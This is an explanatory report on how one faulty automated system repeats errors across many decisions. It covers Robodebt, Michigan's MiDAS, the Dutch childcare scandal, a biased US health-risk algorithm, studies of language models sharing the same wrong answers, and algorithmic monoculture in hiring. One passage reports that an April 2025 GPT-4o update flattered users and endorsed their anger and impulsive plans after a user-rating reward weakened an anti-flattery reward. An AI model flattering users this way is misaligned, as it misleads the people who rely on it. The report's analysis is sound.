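Models may also fail to search when they need to. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about made-up papers and artworks but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it gave a false reference for Andrej Karpathy. If the model decides when to search, it may skip the search for these half-familiar subjects.

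Another difficulty with news is that the right answer keeps changing. An assistant that summarises last month's article perfectly can still name the wrong person as head of a government. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%.

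## How one faulty system repeats an error across many decisions

Officials' slips are mostly random, but a defect in a program causes systematic errors. An organisation that uses one program to decide thousands of cases therefore has to worry about how the program's errors are distributed, as well as how common they are.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

If each of N decisions has a probability p of being wrong, the expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the errors are related. For 100,000 decisions with a 1% error probability, the expected number is 1,000 errors.

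The spread around that average depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one case gives no information about the next, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds ρp(1 − p), which gives:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this.

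| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 31 | Nearly always 900 to 1,100 errors |
| 0.01 | about 995 | An even chance of no errors or about 2,000 |
| 1 | about 9,950 | A 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation more than 30 times as large as it would be if errors were independent. A correlation of about this size results when a single coin toss decides whether a flawless program or one that gets 2% of cases wrong will handle every case. As N grows, the standard deviation of independent errors shrinks relative to their average, but with a ρ of 0.01 it stays at about the size of the average however large N is.

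Sharing a system therefore leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes mass failure possible. The probabilities describe what an organisation knows before it starts using the program. If the program has a defect, everyone whose case triggers it will be affected.

The average number of errors stays the same only if the probability of error, p, does. A good program may well make fewer errors on average than the officials it replaces, but where they made a steady number of mistakes, it brings a small chance of a very large number at once. Automation also tends to increase the number of decisions, N, because each additional one costs almost nothing.

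### Robodebt, step by step

Australia's welfare department had compared tax records with benefit claims for years before Robodebt. The royal commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints, explains that staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that settled nothing, asked the employer for details. Robodebt replaced most of this with an automated process:

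1. A program compared the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared. For the first three tax years it covered, this produced 866,857 possible overpayments.
2. A letter told the person to explain the difference online. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letter.
3. If the person did not reply, or gave no explanation that the department accepted, the program spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.
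4. Wherever the resulting fortnightly income exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department deducted the money from current benefits, took it from tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

The third step caught people who answered truthfully. If they logged on and confirmed that the employer's yearly figure was correct, they got no warning that the program would then average it.

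Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a student benefit. The program averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly declares no earnings while studying, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in all.

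The program also understates her pay by A$1,000 a fortnight in the half of the year when she worked, so its errors cancel over the whole year. The understatement does not help her, because she claimed no benefit while she was working. People mostly claim benefits when their income is low, and a yearly average overstates their income at those times. A formula that looks neutral therefore produced debts far more readily than it revealed underpayments.

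Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, had a similar history. In her evidence to the royal commission, quoted on Austaxpolicy, she said that she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, and that the department had averaged her income over the full year.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of people its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

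According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that lacked a proper legal basis, whether or not the amount was correct. Some people did owe money, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government recovered from them.

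The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. On 23 June 2026 the court approved an additional settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment.

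Robodebt used no machine learning, only fixed rules.

### The same formula in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The agency asked employers to list a worker's pay for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every later week of the quarter while claiming unemployment benefits.

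Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided whether the person had committed fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes the software's "logic trees", which are fixed if-then rules. Failing to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, and so did choosing certain answers on it. If a questionnaire went to an old address and was never returned, the rule treated that the same as an attempt to hide something.

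The state later reviewed the findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that the computer decided alone and cases that it passed to an investigator:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
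|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the reviewed cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The table can't show how much the investigators helped, since the cases the program referred to them may have differed from the rest.

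Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received too much benefit but had not intended fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages for the quarter that the person had not earned during the weeks of the claim. So MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud, a serious error because fraud carries a penalty.

The people affected by the errors brought them to light. Claimants sued in 2015, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a full review. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. That money will go to about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

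### Errors in rules that a program learned

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both machine learning and a fixed rule, and the rule did more financial damage. Parents who received an allowance had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and for years the tax authority held that anyone who could not prove the full payment had no right to any allowance. A parent who received €10,000, owed a contribution of €1,000 and could prove only €800 of it would have to repay all €10,000, although the gap was €200. Officials applied this reading of the law to every such case, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

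Earlier in the process, the authority used machine learning to choose which claims to check. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who checked a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. A model like this can also reinforce its own pattern, because checking one group more often uncovers more mistakes in that group, and those mistakes become training examples.

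The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Many of the best-known cases began when investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of all its clients. An early estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and by 2024 the government had recognised more than 30,000. Parents and their lawyers uncovered the pattern with the help of the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

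A health-risk algorithm in the United States repeated an error that no affected patient could have noticed. Hospitals used the algorithm, a statistical model that had learned its rule from insurance records, to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

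The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital used that prediction as a measure of medical need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict cost accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting this gap would have raised the proportion of Black patients in that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

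Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the error was in what the developers had asked the model to predict. The error recurred for every patient whose past spending understated their illness. Nobody knows how many people missed out on care as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year, but that figure covers many products and is not a count of people harmed.

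The researchers found the error because they had both the scores and independent measures of health, including blood tests. A Black patient who wasn't referred received no letter to dispute and couldn't see that a healthier white patient had been referred.

### Prompts and updates as shared rules

An organisation that uses a language model may have no formula to inspect, but it usually sends every case through the same prompt, which contains fixed instructions and a template with a space for the details of the case. If one sentence in those instructions tells the model to work out fortnightly income from a yearly total, the model will probably divide by 26 and repeat Robodebt's error in every case.

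In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to label US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model labelled every longer contract without the details that came later. The model also recorded more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

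The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department said that staff reviewed the decisions, so the program's mistakes did not necessarily cause the cancellations. But the repeated value is good evidence of a shared error, because a thousand officials who each misread a contract would probably not have arrived at the same figure.

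A model update can have the same effect without anyone changing a prompt. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that limited flattery. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and the change reached everyone using that model at about the same time, so the same tendency appeared across many different conversations.

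Errors caused by a prompt or an update are usually less uniform than those of a fixed rule, because the program samples its output and the wording of each case affects the result. This can make them harder to find. Suppose a defect affects 20,000 of 100,000 cases and produces a wrong answer in 10% of those. About 2,000 people will get a wrong answer, yet a tester who tries ten affected cases has a 35% chance of seeing no error. If a fixed rule failed in every affected case, the tester would see the error on the first try.

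The cause is also harder to identify, because a model update changes billions of numbers at once, whereas a programmer can point to the line of code that divides income by 26. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

### Can a shared error be corrected once?

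Defenders of automation reply that a shared error is easier to fix. Correcting one faulty line in a program fixes it for everyone, while officials with different bad habits have to be corrected one by one. A program that applies a faulty rule also leaves a record of the cases it decided. The Australian government could therefore identify debts based on income averaging and refund people who had never complained, which would not have been possible if clerks had made scattered mistakes.

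The reply is right about the technical work. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions two days after the release, began restoring the old version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the health algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In the benefits cases, however, correction took years:

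| System | Error in use | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, with the last compensation expected in July 2028 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 to August 2015 | Case review until August 2017, settlement approved in January 2024 |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | For years, until October 2019 | Compensation still under way in 2025 |
| Health-risk algorithm | From 2013 at the latest, exposed in 2019 | Hospitals had to adopt a corrected score |
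| GPT-4o update | 25 to 29 April 2025 | Little beyond restoring the old model |

Australia was slow to correct the error even though it was not hard to find. Lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By December 2016, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the welfare department paused the online system in January 2017 to address problems people were having with it, then resumed it with averaging still in place. Most of the 433,000 people probably received their debts after the defect was public, since the online system had produced averaged debts for fewer than 100,000 people by that January.

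Tribunal members also found the error repeatedly, and set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department then obtained other evidence for that person, as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each new claimant had to make the argument again. The department was correcting a shared error one case at a time, even though automation was supposed to let it handle many cases at once.

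The quick correction seems to differ from the slow ones in the cost of admitting the error. OpenAI could restore an older model without paying anyone back, and its users were complaining in public. The Australian government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so abandoning averaging meant giving up much of that money and owing refunds. The comparison is rough, because chatbot flattery and unlawful debts are very different harms, but the programming work does not explain why correcting Robodebt took four years.

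Correcting the program also leaves its past decisions in place. Michigan's staff did not finish reviewing the computer's findings until August 2017, two years after it had stopped making them. A refund cannot restore a tenancy lost in the meantime. The Federal Court's settlement includes a category for people made ill by a death to which a Robodebt had contributed.

Finding errors earlier would reduce that backlog. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. One page of rules would have exposed the averaging in Robodebt. An auditor of a language model would need the prompt, the exact model version and enough test cases to detect an error that appears only some of the time. The auditor would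 also have to repeat the test after every update.

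## Why different language models make the same mistakes

An organisation that distrusts one model's answers can check them against a model from another company. This helps only if the two models tend to fail on different cases. But studies of several hundred models have found that different models often give the same wrong answer, though the causes are much less clear.

### Measuring shared errors

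How often two models agree is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes, because they also agree whenever both are right. If two models each get 90% of questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right, and so agree, on 81% of the questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counting how often the two chose the same wrong option. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among these at random would match a third of the time, or a ninth of the time with ten options.

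These chance rates assume the wrong options are all equally likely to be chosen. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose one wrong option 70% of the time, another 20% and the last 10%. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong would then choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A rate above a third could therefore come from the way the question is written.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and correct for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is:

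κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If each gives the right option a probability of 70% on average and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance. But κ also rises when two models do well on the same questions, even if their wrong answers have nothing in common.

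### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and one by Stanford University, called Helm. Both include exam-style questions from versions of a benchmark called MMLU.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
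| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, but a match that close is hard to explain without one.

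Twenty models also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairings of 60 résumés with 30 jobs. People rated 450 of these pairings too, and a model's error was the gap between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because when a person scores a résumé too low, every model appears to overrate it.

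Because models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them may be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. The figure doesn't support that conclusion if the questions have four options, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

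### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of several factors at once, to find out which pairs of models most often gave the same wrong answer. The table shows the rates their estimates imply. "More accurate" and "less accurate" mean one standard deviation above and below the average model's accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
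|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Different companies, same architecture, average accuracy | 47% | No data |
| Different companies, both more accurate | 45% | 74% |
| Different companies, both less accurate | 39% | 52% |

On Helm, which includes the large companies' private models, accuracy mattered far more than coming from the same company in how often two models made the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture mattered at least as much as accuracy, and models of similar size also made the same mistakes more often. These factors explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, and the rest has other sources.

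Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. κ tended to be higher in the more accurate groups.

Choosing a model from another family does reduce the overlap, but not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether fixed claims were true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

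p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, which used probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If both models accept 20% of false claims, choosing the second model from a different family would cut the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If that second model accepted 25%, the share would be 9.5%, and nearly all the benefit would be gone. The measured benefit was also small, with a shared rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%). A buyer who wants fewer shared errors may therefore do better with a more accurate second model than with an unrelated one.

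### Twenty employers with different models

Hiring is where correlated errors could matter most to an individual, since a person turned down by one employer normally hopes that the next will see the application differently. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Each firm ranked the applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant whom no firm interviewed was systemically excluded, which gives:

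systemic exclusion rate = applicants rejected by every firm/all applicants

If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, when each firm was randomly assigned a language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, they would all interview the same people and 75% of applicants would be excluded. Giving firms models from a single company, or the latest model from each company, excluded somewhat more applicants than random assignment did, but the differences were small compared with the effect of sharing one model.

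The 0.3% figure assumes that firms choose at random and ignore the résumés, so the gap between it and 20% does not measure error. All the firms in a simulated market were filling the same kind of job, but the 60 applicants came in equal numbers from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Up to 40 of them could therefore come from another field, and competent recruiters would also reject many of the same people. A comparison with 20 human recruiters would be useful, but the study does not include one.

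Being excluded from interviews also doesn't always mean being excluded from jobs, because firms that still have a vacancy can go further down their lists. In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. The applicants people had rated highest were less likely to be hired when all the firms shared one model than when they used different ones. These applicants did best when firms used the latest models. The latest models were more alike than randomly chosen models, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Sending out more applications also helped less when firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

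### Agreement on qualifications and agreement on bias

Models might reject the same applicants because they detect the same weaknesses or because they share a prejudice. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations. It tested ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer, before and after post-training.

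In each test, Bone and colleagues gave a model a job vacancy and two invented but realistic profiles from the same occupation, and asked which applicant to interview. They made eight versions of one profile by changing the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. The other profile stayed the same. They ran ten tests for each of 76 occupations, with 20 trials of every version, so each model made 121,600 choices. Halfway through the trials, they swapped the order of the applicants in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

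Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival in more than half of the trials. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. It happened to 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

They measured the part due to qualifications by averaging each applicant's results over all eight versions, which removes the effect of the name and graduation year. The correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377 after post-training. They measured the part due to bias by calculating how each version's result differed from the result for the young white man with the same qualifications. The correlation between those differences rose by only 0.092. Most of the rise in exclusion therefore came from models agreeing more about the parts of the profile other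 than the name and graduation year.

Bias explains why exclusion differed between groups. Post-training lowered the chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points more for older applicants than for younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions of applicants and 14.5% for the younger versions, although their qualifications were identical. The average shifts in favor of Black and female applicants were smaller and depended largely on a few unusual models.

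Calling the larger part "agreement on qualifications" assumes that the models judged qualifications well. Bone and colleagues had no human ratings to check this. They measured how closely the wording of an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. This match explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models. The models may have agreed on who was better suited, but they may also have all favored certain job titles or universities. That would be a shared error, which the method would count as agreement on qualifications.

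The exclusion rates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Bone and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two people, the rates for different groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% with the base models and from 47% to 55% with the post-trained ones. Post-training again raised the rates, and older applicants again did worse, but 17.3% is not an estimate of how many real applicants would be shut out.

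### Sameness in open-ended writing

Models also resemble one another when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity. Two different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

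Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that responses to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data, so some of the sameness remains under the stricter test.

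In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues did not find two such groups in 750 new responses from 15 models, but the river still appeared in 80.5% of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' creative responses were much more alike than people's.

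### What could cause the agreement

Flaws in the tests probably account for some of the shared errors. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 30 questions, and a weak pair of models and a strong pair all give the true answers to them. The weak pair are also both wrong on 300 other questions and give the same answer on 100 of those by chance, so they match on 130 of 330 apparent errors, or 39%. The strong pair are both wrong on only 30 others and match on 10 by chance, so they match on 40 of 60, or 67%. The strong pair appears to share a far larger proportion of its errors, although neither pair shares real errors more often than chance would produce. None of these studies measures how many mistakes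 its answer key contains.

Models can also choose the same wrong answer because they tend to choose the same letter when guessing. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the answer letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation, few patterns remained, and those involved that small model and two pairs of near-identical models.

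But faulty answer keys cannot explain all of the agreement. The hiring choices and the metaphors had no answer key, and some of Gorbett and colleagues' claims leave no room for dispute, such as whether 61 is larger than 72. Goel and colleagues also found that κ was about the same for easy and hard questions, rising only slightly for the hardest. If faulty keys were the main cause, agreement should have been concentrated among the questions that most models got "wrong".

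Shared training data is the most obvious remaining cause, since most developers use the same public web pages and some train on text written by other models. The higher agreement within companies fits this explanation, though models from one company usually share training methods too. The effect of architecture is just as hard to interpret, because many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a released model, and two with the same architecture may also share that model's training.

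Goel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with two Falcon3 models from the same developer. One was a transformer, the usual type of language model, and the other used a different design called Mamba. As base models, the two had a κ of 0.06. The Mamba model's κ with transformers from Meta and Mistral was only 0.01 to 0.02, so a shared developer seemed to matter more than a shared design. After training to follow instructions, however, the Falcon transformer had a higher κ with the Meta and Mistral models (0.16 to 0.17) than with the Falcon Mamba model (0.11). With so few models, this is only weak evidence that post-training makes different companies' transformers more alike.

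Bone and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, but their base models were poor at the task. In two of them, how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had no detectable effect on the choice. Models that choose almost at random cannot agree much, so post-training could raise agreement just by teaching each model to do what the prompt asks, even if no two developers used the same examples.

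Capable models may also converge on the same features because those features are useful. For example, a model that has learned which skills usually go with a job will judge most applicants well, but it will misjudge the same exceptions as any other model that has learned this. This would explain why accurate models from different companies make similar mistakes, but accurate models also tend to be larger and share more training data. The leaderboard results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

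An experiment could separate the effects of training data and training method by training some models on the same data with different methods and others on different data with the same method. Most companies keep their data secret, so outsiders would have to use open models. Bone and colleagues ran a more limited test on Olmo 3, whose developer publishes copies of the model from several stages of training. The disadvantage for older applicants grew from 5 to 10 percentage points when the model trained on example answers, and hardly changed in the later stages. Training on example answers also produced the largest increase in the weight the model gave to relevant skills.

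## What follows when many institutions rely on one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop. The obvious danger is that a single defect affects all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) also showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

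### Two firms and a better algorithm

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain random errors. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

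Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard way to represent noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

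| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it. They get 6.19 each, although they would have got 6.21 each with their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

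The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm must take the algorithm's second choice, but if it uses its own ranking, it may still get its first choice. In this example, the algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, so neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the best candidate goes unhired only if both firms make a mistake, which happens 11.6% of the time.

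Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for recruiters of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided two conditions hold. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is worth more on average than the second person on that list. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

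If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiters, because their first choice may still be available. If the algorithm improves until the firm would do equally well either way, the firm's hire is worth less than if both firms used recruiters, because its rival is stronger. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms will adopt it, even though their hires are worth less in total than if both had used recruiters.

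The conditions always hold in the Mallows model but not in every model of ranking. In Plackett–Luce, a common alternative, sharing a ranking has no effect. An algorithm far more accurate than the recruiters improves the hires even if every firm uses it. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are mostly small. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less. In another, with three firms, the average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552.

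### More firms, and a limit on the loss

The gap can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* models an applicant's score as their true value plus a random error. A shared algorithm gives an applicant the same score at every firm, while separate algorithms make a new error at each firm. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

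With 25 separate algorithms, an applicant has 25 chances to score above the cutoff. If very large errors are rare enough, a good applicant's best score will nearly always be higher than a weak applicant's, and Peng and Garg proved that the market hires only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. If very large errors are common, the highest scores mostly reflect luck, and in the limit the market hires at random. With a shared algorithm, the number of firms makes no difference, because a good applicant who gets an unlucky score is rejected by every firm.

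A shared algorithm does have advantages for applicants. Anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets offers from all of them and can take the job they like best. Separate algorithms also favor people who have the means to send many applications.

Peng and Garg compare markets in which firms have no choice of algorithm. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied firms that can choose. They showed that in any equilibrium, where no firm would gain by being the only one to switch rankings, the hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg devised the two-firm model with Raghavan.)

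The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, with the firms hiring in the same order in both. At each firm's turn in the equilibrium, the person it would have hired in the best arrangement either already works for an earlier firm or is still available. One of these two groups of people accounts for at least half of the best arrangement's value.

- If the people already hired do, the equilibrium includes them and so reaches half.
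- If the people still available do, the firms could, on average, get at least that much by each switching alone to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

The limit assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Prejudice can break the second assumption. If the wrong order can be up to 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as the right one, the best total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the equilibrium total. For a δ of 0.2, that is about 2.6 instead of 2. If rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

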